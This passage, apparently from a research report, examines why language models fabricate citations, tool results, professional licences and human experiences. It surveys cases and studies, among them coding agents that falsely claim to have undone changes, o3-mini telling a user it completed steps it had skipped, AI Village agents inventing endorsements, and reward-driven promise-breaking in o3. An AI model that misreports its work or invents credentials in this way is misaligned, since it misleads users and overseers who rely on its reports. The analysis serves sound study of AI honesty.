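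So the reward account is right about at least one false signal in a widely used model. The case does not show that human graders caused this by preferring answers with sources, since OpenAI describes a fault in training. A reward for using the web tool would teach the model to use it, but would not by itself explain why the model behaved as though it had searched. The model could have learned that from the rest of its training, in which a web call normally precedes an answer based on web pages. Text prediction and reward may therefore both have contributed.

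OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the fault, which would be stronger evidence. Calculator hacking also still occurred in GPT-5.2 and was more common in GPT-5.4, which complicates the account. Correcting the fault may not have removed the behavior from later training, or something else may also encourage it.

The software around the model seems to matter here too. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, Williams and colleagues had it continue real conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2. Calculator hacking was about 21 times as common in actual use as this simulation had predicted, their largest error for that model. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, and suspect that the cause was a different system for generating the replies. If the behaviour depended only on the model and the conversation,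 the two rates should have been closer.

### False reports by coding agents

Coding agents can usually run the commands they describe, so their false reports are harder to blame on missing tools. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 public issue reports about AI coding tools on GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. They labelled 86 as deception, meaning the agent claimed without evidence to have done or investigated something, and 53 as fabrication, which also required false supporting evidence, such as an invented test log. Both labels describe what the agent wrote, not its intent. An incident could have several labels, so the counts may overlap.

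In one report from September 2025, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live system without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. According to the developer, the agent then falsely reported that it had undone the change and that git diff, a command that lists changes to files, showed none. The agent could have gotten the right answer from git diff, but either did not run it or misreported the result.

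In another incident, an agent caused a crash and then gave a false history of changes to the project, shifting the blame away from its own work. This is closer to o3's story about copying a number than to an invented weather report. The agent and o3 had both already made a mistake, and they made up a story when they had to account for what they had done.

These reports cannot show how often agents make false claims. Users are more likely to report failures that waste their time or lose their data, and they may never notice a false claim that does no harm. The 547 incidents also exclude sessions in which nothing went wrong. For comparison, OpenAI's automated graders found misstated or invented tool results in about 0.2% of GPT-5.4's replies in ChatGPT, but that sample excluded OpenAI's coding product.

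The reports also don't identify a cause. An agent might falsely report that it undid a change because it wrote the command and then treated it as finished, as in Gurram's harness. It might have run a command that failed without an error message. It might also have lost track of a long session; Al Hasan and Biswas found 89 incidents in which agents forgot or overrode earlier context. Or training may have rewarded confident reports of completed work, if the graders read the agent's summary and did not inspect the files.

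The record of commands and their outputs would help distinguish these possibilities. If the agent never issued a command to undo the change, it invented its report. If it issued one that failed silently, the case resembles the experiments with unusable data. If the output plainly listed the remaining changes and the agent still reported none, neither a faulty tool nor a faulty harness would explain the false report.

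## Why do models claim licences, expertise and human experience?

When a model falsely claims to be a doctor, someone has usually told it to play one. This may be the user, who picks or writes a character to talk to, or the operator, the business that builds a product on the model and gives it instructions that users often cannot see. But models sometimes claim human experience without being given a character, so these claims may not all have the same cause.

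### Characters that users choose

According to the complaint by the Pennsylvania Department of State, one of its investigators opened a Character.AI account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose Emilie from the many characters listed and described how he had been feeling. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

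Emilie also claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist with the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed a licence there too, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia and gave the false licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by 17 April 2026. The state alleges all of this, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

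Another user had created Emilie, according to *No AI Law, No Problem*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Duane Morris. The complaint quotes the character's public description but not any longer instructions its creator may have written, so it is unclear how much of the career came from the creator and how much the model added.

In an earlier case, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained to regulators about a Character.AI "therapist" that began a chat by claiming to have worked in therapy since 1999 and to hold a clinical licence. Character.AI lets a character's creator write its greeting, so here too a person may have invented the career. The federation also alleged that characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio gave fabricated licence numbers. A model is more likely to have produced these, because characters usually give them in answer to a user's question.

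Character.AI had answered similar criticism before Pennsylvania sued. After the first family lawsuit against the company in October 2024, a spokesperson quoted by Futurism pointed to a notice at the foot of each chat that the character is "not a real person" and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. The spokesperson also mentioned further measures for characters that users had labelled with words such as "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor".

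Emilie was not unusual. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, describes a test by Spotlight PA, a nonprofit newsroom covering the state. Spotlight PA used articles and message boards to find ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter then chose a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one. The reporter listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis and about the character's credentials. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers.

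"Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie, suggested that the symptoms could come from depression. It claimed five years in medicine and gave its licence number as 12345. When the reporter asked a Replika character whether it was a doctor, it at first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. The reporter then told the character that it was a doctor and asked for its licence number, and it gave a false one.

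This exchange suggests that instruction-following is the main reason these characters claim to be doctors, although a single conversation is weak evidence. Instruction-following explains the details less well, because a person who tells a chatbot to be a doctor hasn't specified a licence number or time spent in Philadelphia. Doctors in the training text have careers and licences, so a model writing a doctor's side of a conversation will tend to supply them.

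Kindroid gave White much the same explanation. It said the model writes "plausible-sounding output that matches the role", just as it would invent a court case or a patient's history, and cannot check the medical board's register. The company has an interest in making the number sound like harmless invention, but its explanation is believable, and it combines the role account with the plausible completion account.

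Reward may also contribute. Companion services presumably want characters that stay in role, and training a model on users' ratings could strengthen that habit. But neither the complaint nor White's article contains evidence about training. White reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances, so the behaviour is avoidable. The article does not include the exact instructions used with those assistants, so the difference could be due to their training, their built-in instructions or a less insistent request.

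### Professions that operators assign

An operator can tell a model to act as a professional without asking the user. Someone who types a question into a medical website's chat window may not know that the operator told the model to act as a neurosurgeon, and has not agreed to a role-play.

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested how often models acknowledge being an AI when instructed to be a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician. The study covered 16 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, from Meta, Google, OpenAI and four other developers. For comparison, each model also answered with no instructions and with instructions to be a helpful AI assistant.

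In every conversation, the model answered the same four questions in the same order: how it had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limitations were and how it could justify trusting its own conclusions. The model was never asked directly whether it was an AI. Fifty conversations for each combination of model and instructions produced 19,200 answers, and another model judged whether each answer acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that an AI had written it.

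When the models were given no profession, they acknowledged this in at least 99.8% of answers. When they were given one, the average fell to 36.2%. The rate was 60.1% for the financial adviser, 34.3% for the small business owner, 26.5% for the musician and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. On the opening question about knowledge, it was 35.4% for the financial adviser and 3.8% for the neurosurgeon.

Models may have impersonated the neurosurgeon more readily than the financial adviser because the neurosurgeon's instructions included a more elaborate biography. They described a renowned specialist with 25 years of experience at top medical centres, while the financial adviser's mentioned helping hundreds of clients. Diep tried only one wording for each profession, so the effect of the profession can't be separated from the effect of the biography.

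In one of the neurosurgeon conversations, the model built on such a biography. It described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. The 25 years came from the operator's instructions, but the model apparently added the length of the residency and the number of operations. It also admitted uncertainty and limitations, which a reader could find reassuring while still believing in the surgical career.

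The percentages measure whether answers acknowledged being an AI, so they are only an indirect measure of fabrication. An answer that didn't mention the model's background counted as a failure to acknowledge being an AI even if it contained no false claim, while one that mentioned being an AI counted as an acknowledgement even if it also described treating patients. The judge identified acknowledgements fairly reliably, agreeing with Diep's own labels on 168 of 177 answers.

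Diep then changed the neurosurgeon persona's instructions to see whether a model could keep the role and still acknowledge being an AI. The same models and questions produced another 12,800 answers.

| Change to the instructions | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| No change | 22.7% |
| Say "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Add "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
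| Add "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

Instruction-following explains these results better than a lack of knowledge does. The models said they were AIs in almost every answer when they had no profession to play, and in many answers as the neurosurgeon once the instructions allowed it. They seem to have treated the original instructions as a request to stay in character. The word "roleplaying" may have reinforced this by implying a fiction that the model should maintain.

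This view would also explain why the general instruction to be honest has a weak effect. A model told to be an honest neurosurgeon can play a surgeon who is frank about risks and uncertain diagnoses, without ever saying that it is not a surgeon. The more specific instruction leaves less room for that interpretation. Diep did not test these explanations. The specific instruction raised the rate by more than 10 percentage points in 12 of the 16 models, but the change ranged from a fall of 8.0 points to a rise of 89.5.

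Imitation of human text explains the residency and the operations, as it explains Emilie's career. The role of reward is harder to judge. Across the four professions, the average rate of acknowledgement ranged from 2.8% in one model to 74.2% in another. Model size explained little of this, since models with 10 to 30 billion parameters differed by as much as 57 percentage points. Developers may have rewarded their models to different degrees for obeying instructions about character, but the models also differed in training text and architecture. Comparing versions of the same model before and after each stage of post-training would help separate these influences.

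### Claims and omissions without a persona

Models that aren't playing a character seldom claim a human career when the conversation is about their own expertise. Diep's comparison answers are good evidence of this for open-weight models. False claims of experience still appear in conversations about other topics. o3, for example, claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro while answering as an ordinary assistant.

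Instruction-following cannot explain the model's claim that it ran code on its own laptop, since no one had asked it to play a programmer. Imitation is the most natural explanation, because programmers often write that they ran something on their own machine, and a model that learns to write about code will learn to say this too. Reward during training could reinforce the habit if graders preferred answers that seemed tested. The claim is a fabricated tool result as well as a claim to human experience, so the causes proposed for false tool reports also apply here.

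A model can also fail to mention that it is unqualified, which is not fabrication but can matter to the same reader. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models by asking for advice about 19 descriptions of people, most of whom had a mental health condition. Each description had three versions, written as if by a clinician about a patient, a caregiver about a relative, or a person about themselves. The models had no instructions beyond the question. Only 11% of the 35,055 answers contained a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice.

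The rate was 14% in answers to patients and caregivers and 6% in answers to clinicians. A clinician needs the reminder less, so the difference could reflect a sensible adjustment to the reader. But the clinician's descriptions were in clipped medical shorthand and the patient's were full of misspellings, so the models may have responded to the writing style as well as to the stated relationship.

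Although few answers included a disclaimer, the models recommended seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and 66% of answers to clinicians. A patient who reads "talk to your doctor" can reasonably infer that the adviser is not that doctor. The low rate of disclaimers is therefore less worrying in an ordinary assistant than it would be in a character called Dr. Jenna.

Whether an answer includes a disclaimer seems to depend heavily on the model. Twenty-one of the models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. A later model from the same company, Qwen 3.8 Max, included one in no more than 4% of its answers to any group. Such a large difference within one company suggests that post-training choices matter more than the medical text in the models' training data. Graders might mark a disclaimer down as clutter or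 reward it as responsible, but the audit did not examine how developers trained the models. Diep cites earlier research that found medical disclaimers became less common in newer generations of models, but Flathers and colleagues found no clear trend.

### Why a licence number is a hard case

Emilie's licence number can be seen as part of a fiction the user chose, like the number a scriptwriter would make up for a scene in which a patient asks to see a psychiatrist's licence. But someone who believed the number was real might follow the character's advice about medication or put off seeing a doctor.

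"Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" could be a line in a scene or a serious enquiry from someone who is ill. The model has to judge which from the rest of the conversation, and in Emilie's case the conversation supported both readings. Even a human reader might not have guessed that the user was an investigator running a test.

If a model stays in character with someone who wants the truth, that person may rely on a doctor who does not exist, which is worse than interrupting a story for someone who wanted one. This is a good reason to drop the character whenever a user asks for a credential that people use to make real decisions, even if most of those who ask are only playing.

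A model could sometimes avoid the choice by having a character mention being licensed without giving a number that looks official. This would preserve the story, but the claim would still mislead someone who was asking in earnest. American films often take a similar precaution by giving characters telephone numbers beginning with 555, partly because viewers may dial any number they see on screen. Dr. Jenna's "12345" looks like a placeholder, though a worried reader who had never seen a medical licence might accept it.

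Anyone can look up the licence number in the state's register, while seven years of practice by someone called Emilie would be almost impossible to disprove. Of the character's alleged claims about its career, the number was the easiest to expose, but it was also the strongest reason to trust the character. Being easy to check helps little if few people check. Readers rarely opened the links in the trust experiment by Ding and colleagues, and an official-looking number may discourage checking by making it seem unnecessary.

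### What the law requires

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is the most direct rule. It makes companies that develop or deploy AI subject to the state's existing bans on falsely implying a healthcare licence. Neither their advertising nor the system's output may use titles or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The boards that license each health profession can enforce the law. It does not cover other professions, such as financial advisers.

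Other states restrict the service itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. A ban on AI therapy may not cover a chatbot character that claims to be a surgeon, and it can apply to a therapy chatbot that discloses that it is a machine.

Pennsylvania had no chatbot law when it sued, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Its Senate had passed a bill in March 2026 that would require chatbots to remind users frequently that they are not talking to a person, but the House had not voted on it by June. The state relies on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence to practise medicine or attempt to offer to do so. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. It argues that Character Technologies itself practised medicine by letting a character present itself to the public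 as a licensed doctor. In *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania said it was seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply before the court's final decision.

The hardest question for these laws is how they treat role-play. Emilie's creator, the company that ran the model and the user who started the conversation all contributed to the false claim. A professional title normally implies a licence, but it is unclear whether it still does under a notice that everything is fiction. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she was not convinced users take in such disclaimers. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) warns companies that regulators are looking more closely at whether disclaimers work.

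Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. If they do, a state may have more difficulty restricting what its characters claim. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) describes the main ruling so far, in a Florida mother's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 the federal judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without resolving the question.

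Pennsylvania's case may not settle these questions either. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against an American company, but governments enforcing their regulations are exempt, so the state may be able to continue. Two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, listed conditions for any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that one condition was to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that a draft sale contract included none of the states' nine conditions.

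On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, including its AI models, for more than $32 million. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would keep the platform running and maintain its safety standards, but did not mention characters that pose as professionals. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

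## Does the model know that what it says is false?

Calling a fabricated citation, credential or tool result a lie implies that the model knew it was false. Sometimes the model has no way to know, but in other cases it has the relevant information, which may even appear in its written reasoning.

### Ignorance, unused information and knowing falsehood

A model that produces a false signal can be in one of three states:

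| State | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model has no information that the signal is false | It gives the false answer however anyone asks, and researchers find no trace of the truth in its internal activity |
| Unused information | The model has the information, but this does not affect the answer | It gives the right answer to a differently worded question or in a separate session |
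| Knowing falsehood | The model uses the information and makes the false claim anyway | Its reasoning states the truth and plans the false answer, or its honesty changes with what it expects to gain |

"Knowing" here refers only to information and its effect on the answer. It implies nothing about consciousness.

A model is most likely to be unaware that its statement is false when it invents a citation, because no text lists all nonexistent papers. It is less likely to be unaware when it reports a false tool result, since the conversation usually shows whether a tool ran. A claim of human experience conflicts with general knowledge that almost any current model has, such as the fact that programs do not own laptops.

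A model can have the right information and still give a wrong answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that such errors were common across the models and datasets they tested, after separating them from errors made when the model lacked the right answer. The experiments with failed tools also suggest this, because instructing models to state whether retrieval had succeeded nearly eliminated dishonest responses.

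A model's later admission is weaker evidence that it knew its claim was false. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a commercial model that told a user it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data, the model agreed and apologised. It may have known this all along, but the user had just told it, and a model that tends to agree with users might have accepted a false correction too. A neutral question, such as how it knew the time, would have been a better test.

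### Asking a model about its own references

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models give consistent answers about the references they produce. They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact phrase found nothing. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles. The researchers then asked each model in three separate sessions who had written each of its titles, and had the model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped.

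The paper illustrates the method with the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". One answer named Mark Braverman and three co-authors, while another named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai.

GPT-4's answers about who wrote a paper agreed more closely for a real title than for an invented one roughly 88% of the time. Asking GPT-4 directly whether a title existed worked about as well (89%). For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, comparing answers about authorship worked better than asking directly. None of the methods was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models.

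Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can be said to "know" when it is hallucinating a reference. This report calls this unused information, because GPT-4 could often recognise an invented title but had produced it anyway. That term may overstate what information the model had at the time, since it writes a title piece by piece and cannot judge whether the whole title is familiar until it has finished. A model that reasons before answering could check the title first, but the older models in this experiment listed titles without that step.

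Consistent answers do not prove that a reference is real. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors for it in all three sessions. Those two people wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Each time, the model apparently guessed the most likely authors from the invented book's title.

The sessions also have to be separate, because a model that can see its earlier answer may copy it. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in multi-turn conversations, found that models repeat their own incorrect references in later turns. Agreement within one conversation is therefore weak evidence of what the model remembers.

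### Reasoning that plans a false answer

The most direct evidence that a model knows its output is false comes from chains of thought. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (September 2024) describes a user who asked o1-preview, an early reasoning model, for more references about brownies. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". It then gave a link to a brownie recipe on the website Sally's Baking Addiction, followed by eleven more references. According to OpenAI, none of them existed.

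Participants in the online discussion *why is o1 so deceptive* disagreed about what this showed. One argued that the model must have known the user wanted real references. Another pointed out that Sally's Baking Addiction is a real site with many brownie recipes, and that a related model, GPT-4o, seemed to take the invented address for a real one. On that view, o1-preview might have been making its best guess at an address.

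The reasoning shows that the model had information about its inability to look up links, but it gave links to the user without mentioning this. This is strong evidence that the model knew it had not checked the links, but weaker evidence that it knew they were false.

OpenAI used GPT-4o to review 102,443 of o1-preview's responses to artificial prompts. It flagged 389 (0.38%) as intentional hallucinations, meaning that the reasoning contained some evidence that o1-preview was aware the answer was incorrect. Most involved requests for articles, websites, books or similar sources that o1-preview could not check.

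The monitor had been right in 92% of cases in a small validation set, but we can't tell from that how many of the 389 were genuine. Its false-alarm rate must have been below 8%, because at that rate it would have wrongly flagged over 8,000 honest responses, and it flagged only 811 responses for any reason. But a rate of just 0.3% would still produce about 300 false alarms.

The December edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports a lower rate of 0.04% for o1. In one example, OpenAI writes that the model's reasoning suggested it knew it could not find references. The model then cited a 2018 article on X-ray optics that OpenAI could not find in a quick search. The lines of reasoning that OpenAI published do not mention a failure to find references, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's description.

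Halstead and Westover found a clearer case with o3-mini, a later reasoning model. They gave it a short program that factors a number by trying each possible divisor in turn, and told it to follow every step by hand and report whether it had skipped any. For the number 6,340,427, this meant checking about 2,500 divisors. A comment in the program falsely implied that the number was prime, when it is 1,861 × 3,407.

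According to the summary of its reasoning, o3-mini used shortcuts, noticed that it had skipped steps, and decided to tell the user that it had not. That assurance was a knowing falsehood. Its answer also falsely claimed that the number was prime, but it seems to have believed this, so that claim was an ordinary error. Halstead and Westover chose this example because it was unusually blatant.

When the researchers removed the comment about a prime number, the model still almost always said the number was prime, but it was much less likely to claim that it had followed every step. They suggest the comment made the model more confident that following the instructions would have led to the same answer. A grader that sees only the answer won't penalize the model for claiming to have followed the instructions, as long as the answer is right.

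Halstead and Westover also tried five versions of the prompt on o1-preview and o1, about 30 times each. o1 falsely claimed to have followed the procedure in 123 of 150 attempts and admitted it had not in 3. o1-preview made the false claim in 61 attempts and admitted it had not followed the procedure in 60. Halstead and Westover attribute the difference to a stage of reinforcement learning that only o1 had been through, though they acknowledge that o1 may have had other extra training too. By contrast, OpenAI's monitor detected fewer intentional hallucinations in o1 than in o1-preview. A model can evidently become less likely to invent references while becoming more likely to misreport how it reached an answer.

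Experiments can also have a model write down its plan before it speaks. *When Agents Lie* describes games in which three frontier models wrote a private plan, announced a move to the other players and then acted. When a model's action differed from its announcement, its private plan usually already included that action, and under the most deceptive conditions it did so in over 90% of cases. This shows that models can plan a false statement, but because the games give players a reason to bluff, it does not show how often models do so when a user asks for a reading list.

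### Chains of thought as evidence

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reaches its answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied two versions of o3 saved during training. In tests that set the grader's wishes against other people's, the models reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but did what the grader favoured in 39% to 42%. So in some cases a model probably acted on information that its reasoning never mentioned.

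A model's written reasoning can also misstate why it gave an answer. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) cites research in which models wrote elaborate justifications for answers that superficial features of the prompt had determined. This also happens with ordinary questions, where a model may lean towards yes or no and then justify whichever answer it gives.

Sometimes the reasoning itself contains fabrications. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined how models justified accepting misleading information they were given. Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a nonexistent village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) reports that even the most faithful released model in its comparison fabricated about one in seven claims in its reasoning. For one series of chemistry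 models, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers left the fabrication rate at about 22%.

A model's answer can contradict its reasoning without being a lie. In the experiment with misleading information, Gemini concluded in one chain of thought that the document was wrong, but its answer still followed the document. Nothing in the published description suggests a plan to mislead. The model may just have failed to use that conclusion in its answer.

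An explicit plan to hide something is therefore much better evidence of what information the model had than reasoning that doesn't mention it. When a model accurately describes a limit in its reasoning, decides to hide it and then does so in its answer, the simplest explanation is that it used that information. If the reasoning doesn't mention that a source is fake, the model may still have had that information. Summaries of reasoning call for extra caution because the ones OpenAI shows users have been rewritten by another model, and the o3-mini example relies on such a summary.

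Changing what a model believes and seeing its answer change is more convincing than reading its reasoning. Halstead and Westover did this on a small scale by removing the misleading comment. Højmark and colleagues did it more systematically, and their results are relevant to an earlier argument about o3.

### The dispute over o3

After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, users noticed that it made claims that could be true only of a person, such as having spent a weekend reading some documents. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that these were not lies, for three reasons:

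1. Nobody would believe them, and a model as capable as o3 could presumably work that out.
2. Nobody would gain if a user did believe them. The reading had taken 36 seconds, and a user would prefer that to a weekend.
3. A person who had done the same task could honestly say the same thing.

nostalgebraist concluded that o3 was improvising human behaviour, much as a base model does when it continues a text about a person. This is a form of the role account. nostalgebraist accepted that o3 might gain something if a user believed that it had a laptop or had made phone calls, but thought those claims were just as obviously false.

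Another participant replied that o3 was behaving exactly as expected of a model that had learned to exploit model-graded rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a grader model awards points for each criterion an answer seems to meet. If one criterion is careful research, an answer that mentions a weekend of reading might score higher than one that does not.

Training can reward a claim even if no user would believe it, because the reward depends on the grader's reaction. A grader checking for careful research may not consider whether a claim about the model's weekend could be true. Some of o3's claims, such as those about running code on a laptop, were also easier to believe than others.

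The argument that nobody gains has a similar weakness, because training can strengthen a habit that is rewarded only some of the time. Suppose that claiming to have worked carefully adds 0.1 points in three out of ten training tasks and makes no difference in the rest. The average gain is 0.03 points, so training strengthens the habit. Unless the model learns to tell the tasks apart, it may make the claim in all of them, and later to users who would rather it didn't. But if the claim lowered the score by 0.05 points in each of the other seven tasks, the average would be slightly below zero and training would discourage it.

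In a shorter account of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, a habit that requires no thought about reward.

A person could honestly say the same thing, but that fits both explanations. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally. So o3 could have learned to mention a weekend of reading from human text, and reward could have made it do so more often.

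The reply shows only that reward could have produced these claims, and almost any false claim might once have pleased some grader. To be testable, the reply has to predict which claims appear. If reward is responsible, invented experiences should mostly make the work look more thorough. If o3 is imitating people, it should also mention getting distracted, skimming the last chapter or putting the task off. Researchers could count both kinds of detail in a large sample of conversations, and compare versions of o3 from before and after the relevant training.

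The later experiment by Højmark and colleagues makes the reply more plausible. They took versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. One copy of each learned from artificial documents that graders reward completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

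A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. OpenAI also reports that o3 reasoned more about how its tasks were graded as this kind of training went on.

This is good evidence that training made o3 more willing to be dishonest when it expected a reward for it. But breaking a promise to finish a task is quite different from mentioning a weekend, and the versions tested were not the one OpenAI released.

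The two sides were also partly answering different questions, because knowing where a habit came from does not settle what the model knows when it repeats the habit. nostalgebraist makes a good case that o3's claim about a weekend was not a calculated lie, since o3 had so little to gain from it, but the habit could still have come from reward.

### The AI Village emails

The AI Village is a long-running project in which AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, pursue open-ended goals together. Tekofsky describes in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* how four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

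One goal was to reduce global poverty, and the agents were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The only charity that replied, Heifer International, declined in separate messages to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet reasoned that the refusal showed the charity had "read and reviewed our tool". It then told the other agents that Heifer had validated the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 later wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Opus wrote that Heifer had validated it and was deploying it globally.

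Sonnet seems to have made its first claim through a mistake in reasoning, by interpreting a polite refusal too generously. Opus is harder to classify because it had understood its own rejection correctly, and the notes in all its prompts recorded both the rejection and Sonnet's claim. Tekofsky found no intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning and suggests "doublethink", in which a model holds two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

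Unused information best describes what Opus did at first, but it explains the later emails less well. Nothing in the notes indicated that Heifer was deploying the tool anywhere, so Opus had to make that up, and its exaggerations consistently favoured the tool. This pattern could reflect strategy, but it could also come from imitating promotional emails written by people, which exaggerate in one direction too. A better test would be to ask Opus, just before it wrote an email, whether Heifer was using the tool. If it answered no and then wrote the opposite, it would be much less likely that it had simply failed to notice the contradiction.

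In a later batch of emails promoting a puzzle game, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers. Its reasoning mentioned only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which gives the purpose of the numbers but not whether they were real. This is closer to knowing falsehood than anything in the Heifer emails, but it is not an admission.

What a model knows can also change over time. When o3 could not find some information in the Village, it often made up a placeholder, such as a name for a Twitter account. The agents' notes are compressed as they grow, and Tekofsky suggests that this can remove the record that a name was invented. o3 would then pass on the name, no longer knowing that it had made it up.

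### Indifference to truth

Some philosophers think that lying is the wrong concept for these fabrications. In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, from bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks and colleagues, who argue that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". DeVilling traces this indifference to RLHF, which he thinks rewards seeming reliable and gives no weight to truth.

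DeVilling defines a statement as bullshit if the impression it makes on the audience shapes it more than the evidence does. This avoids the common objection that indifference is an attitude and a program may not have attitudes, because the definition doesn't depend on what the speaker feels. It allows for "bullshit without bullshitter".

The strongest objection to the view that models are indifferent to the truth is that their answers depend on it. Models are much more reliable on literature they have probably seen often, whereas an indifferent model would invent a reference just as readily when it remembered a real one. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most questions in a test of obscure facts, which is hard to explain if it was not sensitive to what it knew. DeVilling's claim about RLHF is also too strong, because graders can penalize the errors they notice, even if they miss many others.

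This objection defeats the claim that models are indifferent to truth in general, but some of their answers still fit Frankfurt's description. o1-preview wrote in its reasoning that it could not retrieve real links and settled for plausible ones, as if only their appearance mattered. o3-mini, by contrast, noticed that it had skipped steps but told the user that it had completed them. It had to keep track of the truth to say the opposite, and Frankfurt thought that keeping track of the truth distinguished a liar.

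## Do these fabrications share one cause?

An invented reference, a false test report and a model's claim to be wearing a blue blazer could all come from the same training. If graders reward answers that seem helpful or persuasive, a model might learn a general habit of adding whatever makes an answer look better supported. This explanation extends the reward account to every kind of fabricated signal, and researchers can test its predictions.

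### What each account predicts

If all fabrications had a single cause of this sort, every kind should become more common when developers strengthen that cause, for example by training harder on users' approval. Models that invent many references should also invent many tool results, and an intervention that reduces one kind of fabrication should reduce the others. Base models, whose answers no grader has scored, should fabricate less than the assistants developers make from them.

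The plausible completion account predicts a looser connection, because each kind of fabrication fills in for different missing information. A model with a better memory for publications should invent fewer references, but that memory doesn't help it report the output of a program that never ran. The account also predicts that base models should fabricate readily wherever a citation or a result would normally come next in the text.

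According to the role account, the character a model is playing should affect its claims of credentials and experience but make little difference to a reading list it writes. Base models should also claim credentials and experience at least as often as assistants do, because people wrote most of the first-person text in the base models' training data.

If the different kinds of fabrication do rise and fall together, that alone won't show that reward causes them. A more capable model might recall more papers, use its tools better and more consistently identify itself as a program, each for a different reason.

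### OpenAI's figures for two releases

OpenAI has published rates, per 100,000 replies, for several kinds of false claim in ordinary ChatGPT use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking read conversations, including the hidden chains of thought, and label the last reply in each. They sampled about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and January 2026, and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026.

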